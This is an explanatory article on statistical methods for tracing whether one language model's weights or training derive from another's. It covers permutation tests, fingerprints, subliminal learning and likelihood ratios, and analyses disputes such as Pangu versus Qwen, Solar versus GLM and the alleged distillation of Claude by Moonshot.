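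The test needs to know how closely A and B would match if the null hypothesis were true. Retraining A many times from new random numbers would show this, but at enormous cost. Zhu and colleagues get the same information by renumbering A's hidden units. Let w be A's starting weights and π a renumbering. Standard training methods apply the same rule to every unit, so

train(π(w)) = π(train(w))

Renumbering the units and then training gives the same model as training and then renumbering. Since the starting weights were random, the renumbered start was exactly as likely as the real one. Each renumbered copy is therefore a model that A's training could just as easily have produced. The test then has four steps:

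1. Choose a measure of closeness, such as the total distance between corresponding weights.
2. Compute it for A and B.
3. Renumber A's units at random T times, and compute the closeness of each copy to B.
4. Count how many copies are at least as close to B as A itself is.

The p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies at least as close) / (T + 1)

If the models are independent, A's real numbering of its hidden units has no special relation to B's, so its rank among the shuffled copies is random. This is true whatever text either model learned from and requires no assumptions about how B's developer trained it. Shuffling hidden units tests for a correspondence in numbering that separately trained models do not have, whereas the permutation null for activations shuffles prompts.

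With 99 copies, the p-value cannot be lower than 0.01. A faster version pairs each unit in A with a similar unit in B, one to one, and measures whether paired units tend to have the same number. If r is the rank correlation between the paired positions and h is the number of units, then

t = r √( (h − 2) / (1 − r²) )

has a known distribution for independent models. An MLP in a 7-billion-weight Llama model has 11,008 units. Even a correlation of 0.05 would give a t of about 5.25 and a p-value below one in ten million. The method then combines the p-values from all 32 blocks.

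### Results on 21 Llama-type models

Zhu and colleagues tested every pair among 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture, 210 pairs in all. The tests correctly identified all 69 related pairs. These are some of the results for Llama-2-7B:

| Compared with Llama-2-7B | Inherits its weights? | p-value from weights | p-value from activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-7B | No | 0.60 | 0.25 |
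| Amber | No | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| OpenLLaMA | No | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Vicuna-7B v1.5 | Yes | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Code Llama | Yes | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llemma | Yes | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

The REEF results implied a CKA of 0.65 to 0.69 between OpenLLaMA and Llama-2-7B, but the two models show no sign of a relationship here. Code Llama and Llemma are still clearly related to Llama-2-7B, even after training on hundreds of billions of additional tokens. Comparing next-token probabilities would have been misleading, because Code Llama's differ more from Llama-2-7B's than those of Amber, an unrelated model, do.

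The last column shows that activations can also settle the question if the investigator keeps the original numbering of the hidden units. For that test, Zhu and colleagues fed the models random token sequences and compared the activity of individual hidden units. The test is valid for any inputs, so it avoids the problem of probe sets that every model groups the same way.

The weight test was also applied to a real case, Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral. Comparing it with Llama-2-70B again gave a p-value too small for the computer to represent. Comparing Llama-2-70B with Llama-3.1-70B, which was trained separately, gave a p-value of 0.57.

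A tiny p-value shows that two models share ancestry, but not which one, if either, came from the other. The result is the same whether B came from A or both are fine-tuned versions of a public model C. The exact test also requires both models to have the same architecture.

### What the more flexible test gives up

Pruned models have fewer units than their parents, so an investigator cannot match units by position. Zhu and colleagues' more flexible test uses a structure found in many MLPs, which begin with two parallel projections, called gate and up, and multiply the results unit by unit. The test pairs A's units with B's by gate activity, then again by up activity. If B's units came from A, the two pairings should agree even if the units' positions have changed.

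This test can trace individual blocks. Meta had reported making Llama-3.2-3B by pruning Llama-3.1-8B, and the test identified which of the larger model's 32 blocks had probably supplied the smaller one's 28. In the first block, the 8,192 remaining units appeared to come from across the whole range of the original 14,336. Some tests of lineage can fail when someone deliberately disguises a model's origin, and researchers cannot check a test against every possible disguise.

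The drawback is that the p-values are no longer exact. Two separately trained models might both develop a unit for Python code, and both pairings could then match those units because of convergence. Zhu and colleagues found no sign of this in 141 independent pairs. The p-values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as valid p-values should be.

A control experiment with shared data is less conclusive. Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the OLMo-7B architecture on the same text, from different random starting weights and in a different order. The flexible test gave a p-value of 0.81 after 100 million tokens, then 0.44, 0.34 and finally 0.03 after 18 billion. This decline may well be chance, since four random numbers fall in order one time in 24, but it would also appear if the models were growing more alike. The experiment also covered less than 1% as many tokens as Llama-2-7B's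 training. Convergence from shared data would not invalidate the exact tests, because their validity follows from the random starting weights.

### Comparing blocks without running the models

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, compare weights without using any prompts. An MLP's first matrix, W_in, converts an activation into hidden units, and its second, W_out, converts the result back. Leaving out the nonlinear step in between, the two combine into a single square matrix, the branch product:

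M = W_out W_in

Renumbering the hidden units changes both factors of M but not M itself. The rows and columns of M correspond to the dimensions of the activation, and a fine-tuned copy also inherits the numbering of those dimensions.

Independently trained models have one thing in common here. Their branch products contain a component that multiplies every dimension by the same number, usually a negative one. This component reflects training in general and is no evidence of ancestry, so Thakur and Khoury subtract it:

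R = M − (tr(M) / d) I

where tr(M) is the sum of M's diagonal entries, d is the width and I is the identity matrix. Suppose that A's matrix has rows (−3, 1) and (0, −3), and B's has rows (−3, 0) and (1, −3). Treated as lists of four numbers, they have a cosine of 18/19, or 0.95. After the subtraction, each has a single 1 in a different place, and the cosine is 0.

The method pairs A's blocks with B's and averages the cosines over all L pairs:

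lineage score = (1/L) Σ cos(R_A, R_B)

The investigator then scores A against models known to be independent of it and calls B related to A only if B scores higher than all of them. With n independent models, the p-value is at best 1/(n + 1). Seven models give 0.125, and reaching 0.01 would take 99, far more than anyone is likely to find for a particular architecture and size. Zhu and colleagues' renumbered copies avoid this problem because they take almost no work to make.

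In the main test on language models, Thakur and Khoury made altered versions of small GPT-2-type models and compared them with their originals:

| Relationship to the original | Models | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantized | 6 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Fine-tuned with a small add-on, then merged | 3 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Fine-tuned | 3 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Pruned by 30 to 70% | 9 | 0.937 | 0.855 |
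| Distilled into fresh weights | 3 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Independent | 21 | 0.003 | 0.000 |

No distilled or independent model scored above 0.004, so the separation is complete. But the models had only about 30 million weights and were trained on simple children's stories, and the figures come from three original models, each with one distilled student.

Public models gave a similar result. Llama-2-7B scored 0.995 with its chat version, 0.996 with Vicuna and 0.336 with Code Llama. Six of seven independent models with the same architecture had scores with an absolute value of 0.00005 or less. The paper's table gives 0.0004 for the seventh, OpenLLaMA, but this may be a misprint for 0.00004, because all seven are below 0.00005 according to the text. Code Llama's lower score shows that long training gradually weakens the signature, though 0.336 is still far above the score of any independent model.

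The method works only when the two models have the same depth and width. Like Zhu and colleagues' tests, it cannot show which of two related models came first.

### Fingerprints that ignore the numbering

Comparing weights directly can miss a derived model that has changed shape. Tang and colleagues tested two weight-based methods alongside TrFP, their own method based on how far each layer moves an activation. At a threshold of 0.5, the weight-based methods flagged no unrelated pairs but missed 8% and 6% of the related ones. For the pruned Sheared-LLaMA models, which TrFP identified as related, the simple cosine between weights was 0.02 to 0.03, no higher than for unrelated models.

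Two of TrFP's three measurements were enough to separate related from unrelated models. The relative size of each layer's change alone identified 98% of the related pairs with no false alarms, and adding the total distance moved raised this to 100%. Scores stabilized at 100 to 200 prompts. In a smaller test, TrFP separated one related model from six unrelated ones on each of five prompt collections.

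These are still the team's own measurements, and TrFP lacks the theoretical link to random initialization that the independence tests rely on to be exact. Activations might shift by similar amounts in two models with the same design, recipe and data, even if their seeds differ. Testing such a pair would show whether TrFP detects lineage or a shared recipe.

*Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reduces each model to eight numbers. The method measures how evenly the strength of each layer's gate matrix is spread over its main directions, then averages these measurements within eight bands of depth. It compares two models by the squared correlation between their lists of eight numbers. Nine related pairs scored at least 0.97, six pairs involving quantization, pruning or other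 later changes scored at least 0.91, and 14 unrelated pairs scored at most 0.23.

With only eight numbers each, two random lists have a squared correlation above 0.5 about one time in 20, though scores of 0.97 would be very rare. The method also seems better at identifying a model's family than its parent. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 0.98 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, although its documented parent is Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

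### Traces of the random seed

Some fingerprints come from a model's random initial weights. *Transformers Are Born Biased (2026)* reports that an untrained Transformer has a characteristic profile of biases, which depends on its random seed. After training on about 10 billion tokens of web text, each model's profile still correlated with that of its own starting weights (p below 0.01). Models with different seeds did not acquire the same profile, even when they trained on the same data in the same order. Such a profile can therefore help an investigator distinguish inherited weights from shared training data.

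A model's random starting weights also affect what it writes. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models (2025)* reports that models trained on identical data with the same objective produced distinguishable outputs when only their starting weights, or only the order of the data, differed. The researchers trained classifiers to tell the models' texts apart at six stages of training between 10 billion and 1 trillion tokens. Such a classifier needs examples from each candidate model, and telling two models apart is easier than showing that a third descends from one of them.

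### Distilled students with fresh weights

A distilled student that starts from new random weights inherits none of its teacher's weights. The two models are independent under Zhu and colleagues' definition, and Thakur and Khoury's distilled students scored no higher with their teachers than unrelated models did. A negative weight test therefore can't rule out distillation or shared training data.

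"Distilled" describes where a model's training signal came from, so an investigator still has to find out where its weights came from. Many distilled models start from an existing model's weights. For DeepSeek's R1 distillations, a weight test would point to the Qwen or Llama parent and give no information about the teacher, R1. Zhu and colleagues' flexible test gave a value of about 10⁻⁶³ for DistilGPT2, a smaller distilled version of GPT-2, showing that it shares weights with the original.

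It is much less clear whether the activations of a student with fresh weights resemble its teacher's. Thakur and Khoury tested CKA and SVCCA on their small GPT-2-type models. The AUC for separating descendants from distilled and independent models was 0.86 for CKA and 0.99 for SVCCA. Comparing each of the 21 descendants with each of the 24 other models makes 504 comparisons, 63 of them involving the three distilled students. CKA got about 70 wrong, so it is possible that all three students outscored every descendant, or that none did.

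The SVCCA result is more informative. It had at most seven errors, so the distilled students scored below the descendants in at least 56 of their 63 comparisons. This suggests that distillation left a weaker resemblance than inherited weights did, but it doesn't show whether the students resembled their teachers more than independent models would. The distillation was also weak, raising the rate at which student and teacher agreed on the next word by only 1.4 percentage points.

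Stronger distillation might not produce matching clusters, because two models can have almost identical output probabilities but quite different activations. Researchers could measure the effect by training several students of the same design from fresh weights, each on a different teacher's answers, and comparing every student's activations with every teacher's. If students did not match their own teachers better than they matched the other teachers, activation similarity would be of little use for detecting this kind of distillation.

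### What outputs can reveal

Output-based tests can recognize a nearly unchanged copy. In the word-list comparison from *TokenPrint*, quantized copies overlapped with their originals by 0.92 at eight bits per weight and 0.82 to 0.85 at four, while two different models overlapped by at most 0.81. Distillation into another model changes far more than quantization does, so such small gaps would not help much in detecting distillation.

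Memorized text is more specific evidence. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference (2025)* uses the fact that language models assign high probability to passages from their training and repeat memorized phrases in unrelated contexts. These probabilities and phrases carry traces of both the training data and its order. A random order is useful, like a random start, because another developer using the same documents would almost certainly present them in a different order.

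The method tests whether a model or a piece of text derives from a particular language model. An investigator must be able to query a model to test it, but needs only the words to test a text. If an investigator obtained the examples that B's developer used for distillation, the text test could help show that A wrote them. B's own answers might not retain enough of A's trace after training, especially if the examples covered little that A had memorized.

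### Subliminal learning and shared starting weights

Distillation can also transmit traits that are not visible in the training examples. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, called subliminal learning, by giving a teacher model a preference for a particular animal and having it write sequences of numbers. A student trained on the numbers acquired the preference, although the researchers had filtered out any mention of the animal.

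At first, this looked like a possible test of lineage. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent starting weights. Their theoretical explanation was that when teacher and student start from the same weights, a training step towards the teacher's outputs also moves the student's weights in a direction aligned with the teacher's. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation (2026)* argues that shared starting weights are required because the student must have the same internal structures linking a preference to small changes in the numbers.

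Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, challenge this claim with models from the Pythia and OLMo series, varying what the teacher and student had in common. They trained control students on numbers from a teacher without the preference, and counted how many of the other students had a higher probability of naming the animal than any control:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those, in percentage points |
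|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same start, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different start, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, different start and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same start, different data | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo, different start, same data | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, different start and data | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

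Transfer was far above chance in every row, so it does not require shared starting weights. Sharing them increased transfer considerably in Pythia when the data order differed, but made no clear difference in OLMo when the data differed. Transfer was strongest when teacher and student were copies of the same finished model.

Strong transfer is therefore only a hint that two models share weights. Some Pythia students with different starting weights and data order from their teachers gained as much as 61 percentage points, well above the median for identical models. The strength of transfer also depended on which model was the teacher and which was the student. Part of the signal can come from number frequencies alone. When Tang, Anand and Paulo replaced the teacher's sequences with random ones that kept only those frequencies, Pythia students still showed 40 to 92% of the original effect,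 while OLMo students showed 5 to 36%.

When a teacher and student start as copies of one model, their activations can show how the trait passes between them. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation (2026)* traces the transfer to a single direction in the teacher's activations. Removing that direction while the teacher wrote the training examples eliminated nearly all of the transfer, and adding it to a model without the trait produced examples that transmitted the trait. The student then acquired a closely aligned direction of its own. An investigator can check that alignment with cosine similarity because both models inherited the same coordinates. This would not work for a student trained from newly initialized weights.

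### Reading the fine-tuning data from activation differences

Shared coordinates also let an investigator subtract one model's activations from another's. If the investigator knows that B was fine-tuned from a particular base model, the differences between the two models' activations may reveal what data B was fine-tuned on.

Researchers tested this on 33 models with 1 to 32 billion weights, each fine-tuned for a narrow purpose. They ran 10,000 passages of ordinary text through each model and its base model, recorded a middle layer's activations at the first five tokens, and averaged the differences between the two models at each position. They used the fine-tuned model to translate the average difference into words. For a model trained on false advice about baking, the words included "Cake" and "Culinary", although the passages had nothing to do with baking. Adding the difference to the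 model's activations as it generated text also made its answers resemble the fine-tuning data.

An automated investigator based on GPT-5 used these activation clues to guess each model's training purpose. It could ask each model five questions, and it identified the purpose in general terms for 97% of the models and in detail for 60%. A similar investigator without the clues could ask 50 questions, but its rates were only 12% and 6%, respectively. The method also worked when the researchers compared a fine-tuned chat model with the original base model, so the investigator does not necessarily need the version from just before the narrow fine-tuning.

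The traces seem to come from training intensively on one subject. When the researchers mixed the fine-tuning documents with an equal amount of ordinary text, the automated investigator could no longer identify the purpose of the one model they tested. A teacher's answers to a wide range of questions would be more like that mixture than like thousands of documents about cakes. Activation differences might therefore show that B's developer had distilled a teacher's answers on one subject, but they would probably reveal much less about general-purpose distillation.

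## How should a match be weighed in a dispute over copying?

Suppose B matches A more closely than chance would explain, and A's developer accuses B's developer of copying. Anyone judging the dispute then needs to estimate the probability that B derives from A, given the score. That probability depends on how often other models score as high and on how plausible copying was before anyone compared the two.

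### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio (LR) measures how much better one explanation predicts the evidence than another does:

LR = P(score | B derives from A) / P(score | the alternative)

Here P(score | X) is the probability of getting such a score if X is true. To update a belief, the investigator multiplies the earlier odds by the ratio:

new odds = earlier odds × LR

Suppose the odds that B derives from A were 1 to 99 before the comparison, a probability of 1%, and the score is ten times as likely if B derives from A as under the alternative. The new odds are 10 to 99, so the probability that B derives from A is 10/109, or about 9%.

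Counting models gives the same answer. Among 10,000 models in B's position, 100 derive from A and 9,900 do not. If half of the derived models and 5% of the others reach the score, then 50 derived models and 495 others reach it, so about 9% of the models with that score (50 of 545) derive from A. It would be a serious mistake to conclude from the 5% figure that B is 95% likely to be a copy.

The starting odds have to come from something other than the score. Missing documentation is a poor reason to raise them because it is so common. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a finding that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, document no parent. How B came under suspicion matters more. If A's developer compared A with 500 unrelated models, and 1% of such models reach the score by chance, about five of them will appear to be copies. A model found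 through such a search should therefore have lower starting odds than one named by a former employee.

### Naming the alternative

"B does not derive from A" covers several different histories, and they do not predict the same scores. These assumed figures show how much the choice can matter:

| History of B | Chance of a score of 0.8 or more | LR for derivation against this history |
|---|---|---|
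| Derives from A | 60% | |
| Same corpus and recipe as A, no inherited weights | 50% | 1.2 |
| Unrelated to A | 2% | 30 |

The same score is strong evidence for derivation over no relation, but almost no evidence for derivation over a shared corpus. Suppose the investigator starts with probabilities of 1% for derivation, 9% for a shared corpus and 90% for no relation. Multiplying each by the chance of getting the score if that explanation were true, then rescaling so that they add up to 100%, gives about 9%, 65% and 26%. An investigator who left out the shared corpus and started with 1% for derivation and 99% for no relation would have put derivation at 23%.

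Real measurements vary just as widely. In the large test by Tang and colleagues, every pair reached REEF's threshold of 0.5, whether or not the models were related, so reaching it had a likelihood ratio of 1. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, report better results for REEF on LeaFBench, a benchmark of models with known histories. With the threshold set so that 1% of unrelated pairs passed, 63.4% of derived pairs passed. That is a ratio of about 63, which would raise a 1% prior probability of derivation to 39%. A score below the threshold would have a ratio of 0.37, which is only mild evidence against derivation.

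A ratio of 63 against unrelated models doesn't apply to models trained on a common corpus. In *TokenPrint*'s word-list comparison, models trained on identical data scored about as high as fine-tuned pairs, so the ratio on that measure would be near 1.

Investigators can multiply the likelihood ratios from two pieces of evidence only if the two are independent under each explanation. CKA and RSA scores from the same prompts are not independent, because whatever made one high probably made the other high too.

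### A testing procedure

An investigation that takes these problems seriously could run as follows:

1. Write down the allegation and the alternatives to it. "B inherits A's weights" and "B learned from A's answers" are separate allegations and need separate tests.
2. Fix the probe set, the layers, the way of turning each prompt into one vector, and the score, before computing anything.
3. Compute a debiased score and run the permutation null. If the match does not exceed chance, there is nothing to explain.
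4. Score reference pairs of each known kind with exactly the same settings.
5. Report where the suspect pair falls in each group, along with the number of pairs in the group.
6. If both models' weights are available, test them for inheritance.

Step 2 greatly limits the choice of analysis. Three probe sets, 32 layers and four scores allow 384 different analyses, and an accuser who tries them all will usually find one that looks like strong evidence of copying. Zhang and Goldstein found REEF scores above 0.9 between some layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B-Base, which different companies developed independently. The defence can likewise search for the lowest score. If publishing the prompts in advance would let B's developer train B to hide the resemblance, the investigator can publish a cryptographic hash of the list first and release the prompts afterwards. The hash is a short code that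 would no longer match the list if anyone changed a prompt.

For step 4, models already described offer examples of each kind:

| Kind of pair | Example | What a suspect score in this range leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Derived | Llama-2-7B and Code Llama | Inherited weights |
| Same data | Pythia-6.9B and GPT-NeoX-20B | A shared corpus |
| Same developer | Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-1.7B | A shared recipe or similar data |
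| Same architecture | Llama-2-7B and OpenLLaMA | A shared design |
| Unrelated | Falcon3-7B and OLMo-2-7B | Ordinary convergence |

The groups will often overlap, and if a suspect pair falls in the overlap, its match remains unexplained. The reference models should also resemble A and B in age and ability, since stronger models may agree more with each other. The derived group should include heavily retrained models as well as light fine-tunes. Otherwise, copies will look easier to recognize than they are.

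Bin Adil and Aamir show how a reference group can set a threshold. Part of their tool tests whether a model is a merge of two parents by measuring how much a second parent reduces the error left by the best single one. An exact merge scores near 1, and a merge fine-tuned afterwards scores about 0.4. But a model that is only a sibling of one candidate still scores about 0.25, because an irrelevant second parent always removes a little error by chance. They therefore call a model a merge only if it scores at least 0.30.

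The size of each group limits what step 5 can establish. If A and B score higher than all 20 independent pairs of unrelated models, about 14% of unrelated pairs could still score that high, because at that rate all 20 would score lower about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). With that cautious estimate, the likelihood ratio is at most about 7. Supporting a ratio of 100 would take about 300 independent pairs, and pairs that reuse the same few models count for less.

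Even a perfect score on a small benchmark leaves the false-positive rate uncertain. Bin Adil and Aamir tested their tool on 15 models against eight candidate parents, which made 13 true pairs and 107 false ones. The tool identified all the true pairs and flagged none of the false ones. The false-positive rate could still be as high as 2.8%, which would give a match a likelihood ratio of about 36. With prior odds of 1 to 99, a match would then raise the probability to only 27%. The real rate may be far lower, but 107 comparisons are too few to show that.

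The tool is designed on the principle that a false accusation is worse than a missed copy. It reports a match only when its estimated probability is at least 0.90, and describes results between 0.50 and 0.90 as suggestive. When it can't compute a measurement, it fills in the average for unrelated pairs, so missing evidence does not count against the suspect model. Its reports list the scores of unrelated pairs next to the suspect model's and describe the weights as "statistically consistent with derivation", without accusing anyone of copying.

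### Why the weights come last and count most

Step 6 can change the conclusion. Suppose a weight test gives a result that 90% of derived models would produce, but only one in a million independent models would. The likelihood ratio is then 900,000, which raises a 1% probability that one model was derived from the other to about 99.99%. The ratio is about as large if the alternative is that the two models were trained separately on the same corpus, because shared training data doesn't align their weights. But it is close to 1 if the alternative is that both descend from a third model.

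The exact tests by Zhu and colleagues need two models of the same shape. Zhang and Goldstein offer a test that tolerates different sizes and tokenizers. It starts from the embedding matrices, the tables in which each model looks up a vector for every token. For the tokens that both vocabularies contain, it finds the rotation that best maps one model's vectors onto the other's. If B inherited its weights, that rotation should be close to a simple reordering of the dimensions, and usually to no change at all. Let c measure the agreement between the rotation and the closest reordering, with a maximum of n, the width. Then

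log p ≤ log(n!) − c²/2

where n! is the number of possible reorderings, which the test has to allow for because it picks the best one. At a width of 896, log(n!) is about 5,199, so c has to exceed about 102 before the result means anything.

They tried this on Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has that width, after discarding its embeddings and starting to train new ones with a different tokenizer. After 1.64 billion tokens of training, c was 94.5 and the test detected no match. After 3.28 billion, c was 179.6, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰. The new embeddings had adapted to the inherited layers and so taken on the old numbering of the dimensions.

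Another experiment tested whether shared training data could explain a match. It used four small models, trained with two random seeds and two datasets in every combination. Models with the same seed matched even when their data differed, and models with different seeds did not match even when their data was the same. The test therefore counts two models with the same random start as related, even though neither derives from the other. It also cannot show which of two related models came first. The p-values are less exact than they look, because the proof that every rotation is equally likely for independent models covers only untrained embeddings. For trained embeddings, the evidence is that independent pairs in the experiments showed no significant match.

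### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

In July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had built its model Pangu Pro MoE by upcycling Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Upcycling means copying an ordinary model's weights into a larger mixture-of-experts (MoE) design and training further. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the feed-forward units.

The evidence came from the models' weights rather than their activations. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) computed the standard deviation of the numbers in each of four attention matrices in every layer. This gives four curves per model, showing how the spread of the weights changes with depth. The correlations between Pangu's curves and Qwen's were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927.

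The paper supplied reference pairs. Among twelve models, most correlations fell between 0.3 and 0.7. Some known derivatives kept nearly the same curves as their parents. One of these, which Alibaba made by upcycling, is the closest precedent for the alleged copying. The feed-forward weights of Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B also had similar curves, while those of two different Qwen models did not. On LeaFBench, Zhang and Goldstein found that the same method identified 99.2% of derived pairs at a 1% false-positive rate, much better than REEF. The correlation is substantial evidence against the possibility that Pangu is unrelated to Qwen.

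The match does less to rule out a shared recipe. Yoon and colleagues report correlations of 0.4 to 0.9 within the Qwen family, the highest of which is close to the disputed 0.927. Some Qwen models may descend from others, though, which would make them poor examples of unrelated models with one recipe. The method also reduces each matrix to one number per layer, and two curves that both rise steadily with depth correlate strongly whatever the models' histories. A match between individual weights or dimensions would be stronger evidence of copying.

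Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim the next day, stating that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). The lab said it had developed Pangu independently and that it was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's own Ascend chips.

TMTPost reported that the accusers' second argument was a copyright notice in Huawei's published code files, which read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". According to Zhang (2025), *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, the lab replied that it had used parts of other projects' open-source code, as their licences allow, and had marked the copyright in the files. This is a good answer on this point, because a team that trained its own weights with Qwen's public code would leave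 the same notice. The notice therefore has a likelihood ratio near 1 for copied weights.

Yoon and colleagues also accused Huawei of possible fabrication in its technical report and speculated about its commercial motives. A correlation between weights could not establish either claim. Someone later deleted the analysis from GitHub, a code-sharing site, but The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* notes that an archived copy survives. Both models' weights are public, so the dispute can be examined without trusting either side. Zhang and Goldstein included Pangu among 25 models they compared and listed its origin as unclear, but they published its p-values only in a chart and drew no conclusion about it in the text.

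### Upstage's Solar and Zhipu's GLM

A dispute in South Korea ended within three days. On January 1, 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the start-up Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage's Solar Open 100B was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Upstage was one of five teams in a government project that required them to train their models from scratch. The first evaluation, which would eliminate one team, was days away.

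Ko had compared normalization weights. A normalization step rescales each activation and then multiplies every dimension by its own learned weight. KoreaTechDesk reported a cosine similarity of 96.8% between the two models' weights, and Sionic AI later gave it as 0.99. These weights are nearly all positive, so they share an offset that makes their cosine similarity high for almost any two models.

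The company published the missing comparison itself. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* added a model known to derive from GLM, INTELLECT-3, and an independent one from Microsoft, Phi-3.5-MoE. It then recalculated the scores after subtracting each list's average. At the layer with the highest cosine for each pair, the results were:

| Models compared | Relationship | Cosine | Cosine after centring |
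|---|---|---|---|
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | Fine-tuned copy | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Solar and GLM | Disputed | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and Solar | Independent | 0.99 | 0.01 to 0.02 |
| Phi and GLM | Independent | 0.99 | 0.01 to 0.02 |

The original cosine barely distinguished a copy from an independent model, so its likelihood ratio was close to 1. Averaged over the whole model, the cosine was also nearly as high between layers at different positions in Solar and GLM (0.94) as between layers at the same position (0.95). If Solar had inherited GLM's layers, the cosine should have been clearly higher at matching positions.

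The centred scores favour Upstage but do not settle the dispute. INTELLECT-3 is a lightly changed copy, and fine-tuning altered fewer than 10% of its normalization weights from the 14th layer onward. Much longer training would alter more of them, and a developer could reset them all. Sionic AI therefore concluded that these weights alone cannot show whether a model is derived from another, and recommended broader methods, including REEF.

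Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, responded at a public briefing on January 2 by disclosing training logs and checkpoints. These records are more direct evidence about copying than any similarity score, because a model trained from scratch should have a continuous series of checkpoints going back to random weights. But the accused party controls such records, so outside experts need to confirm that the series ends in the released model.

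Two of his other arguments were weaker. According to Digital Today, he claimed that because the disputed weights make up only 0.0004% of the model, the other 99.9996% was completely different. But comparing 0.0004% of the weights gives no information about the rest. He also noted that Solar's tokenizer shares only 41% of its vocabulary with the other model's. That is evidence of a separate tokenizer, but Zhang and Goldstein's Qwen experiment shows that a developer can replace a tokenizer and keep the inherited layers.

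Ko apologized on January 3 and said he had gone public before completing further checks, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. Comparison with a single independent reference model would have exposed the problem before he published.

### Moonshot and Claude

The claims against Moonshot AI concern distillation. The Straits Times article *Anthropic says China's AI tigers are copycats* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed in February 2026 what they called evidence that leading Chinese laboratories had distilled their models. In July, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the more specific claim about Kimi K3 and Fable, one of Anthropic's Claude models.

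Kratsios wrote that the US government had "information" about this, and that Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between methods of access to avoid detection. His statements in SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) describe how Moonshot supposedly obtained the answers, but include no comparison of weights, activations or outputs. China's embassy denied the allegation. In October, new reports accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as well. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) says those claims are based largely on anonymous sources and statements from US companies, with no public technical evidence to verify them.

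Outsiders cannot check any of this with CKA, because they get only text from Claude, not its activations. Even if Anthropic let a neutral examiner record Fable's activations and follow the procedure above, the examiner would need models known to have been trained from fresh weights on Fable's answers, and similar models known not to have been trained on them. Nobody has yet shown that models trained this way match their teacher's activations better than other models do. Without that evidence, the likelihood ratio is unknown, and neither a high nor a low CKA score would settle the dispute.

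Distillation through a chat service copies no weights, although one commentator told The Straits Times that China is "in effect, stealing the weights" of American models. If Kimi K3 started from Moonshot's own random weights, a weight test should therefore find no match even if the distillation allegation were entirely true. A positive result would point to a leak or theft of the weights themselves, which Kratsios did not allege.

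### What outputs and records can add

Anyone can examine a model's outputs, and in one case they helped expose a copy. In 2024, critics showed that the Llama3-V project had largely copied MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a Chinese model that takes both pictures and text. Zhang and Goldstein report that part of the evidence came from asking for the modern equivalents of rare inscriptions on oracle bones, which carry some of the oldest Chinese writing. An unrelated model would have had little chance to learn the answers, so correct ones had a high likelihood ratio. Ordinary questions are much less useful because unrelated models often give nearly identical answers to open-ended prompts.

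Suppose an open-weight model says its name is Claude. This would be far more likely if the model had learned from Claude's answers than if it had never encountered any. But a developer could also have collected such answers from conversations people posted on the web, without ever prompting Claude. The model could be about as likely to call itself Claude in that case as if the developer had prompted Claude for training data, which would make the likelihood ratio between the two explanations close to 1. An investigator could estimate this ratio by asking other models trained on recent web text the same question, in the same words and without hidden instructions about identity.

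The two companies' records could distinguish these histories. Anthropic's logs could show which accounts sent large numbers of systematic prompts and what answers they received, and Moonshot's training files could show whether those answers were used to train Kimi K3. Long passages found in both the logs and the training files would be very hard to explain by convergence. If the accounts had received those answers privately, accidental copying from the public web would also be hard to believe.
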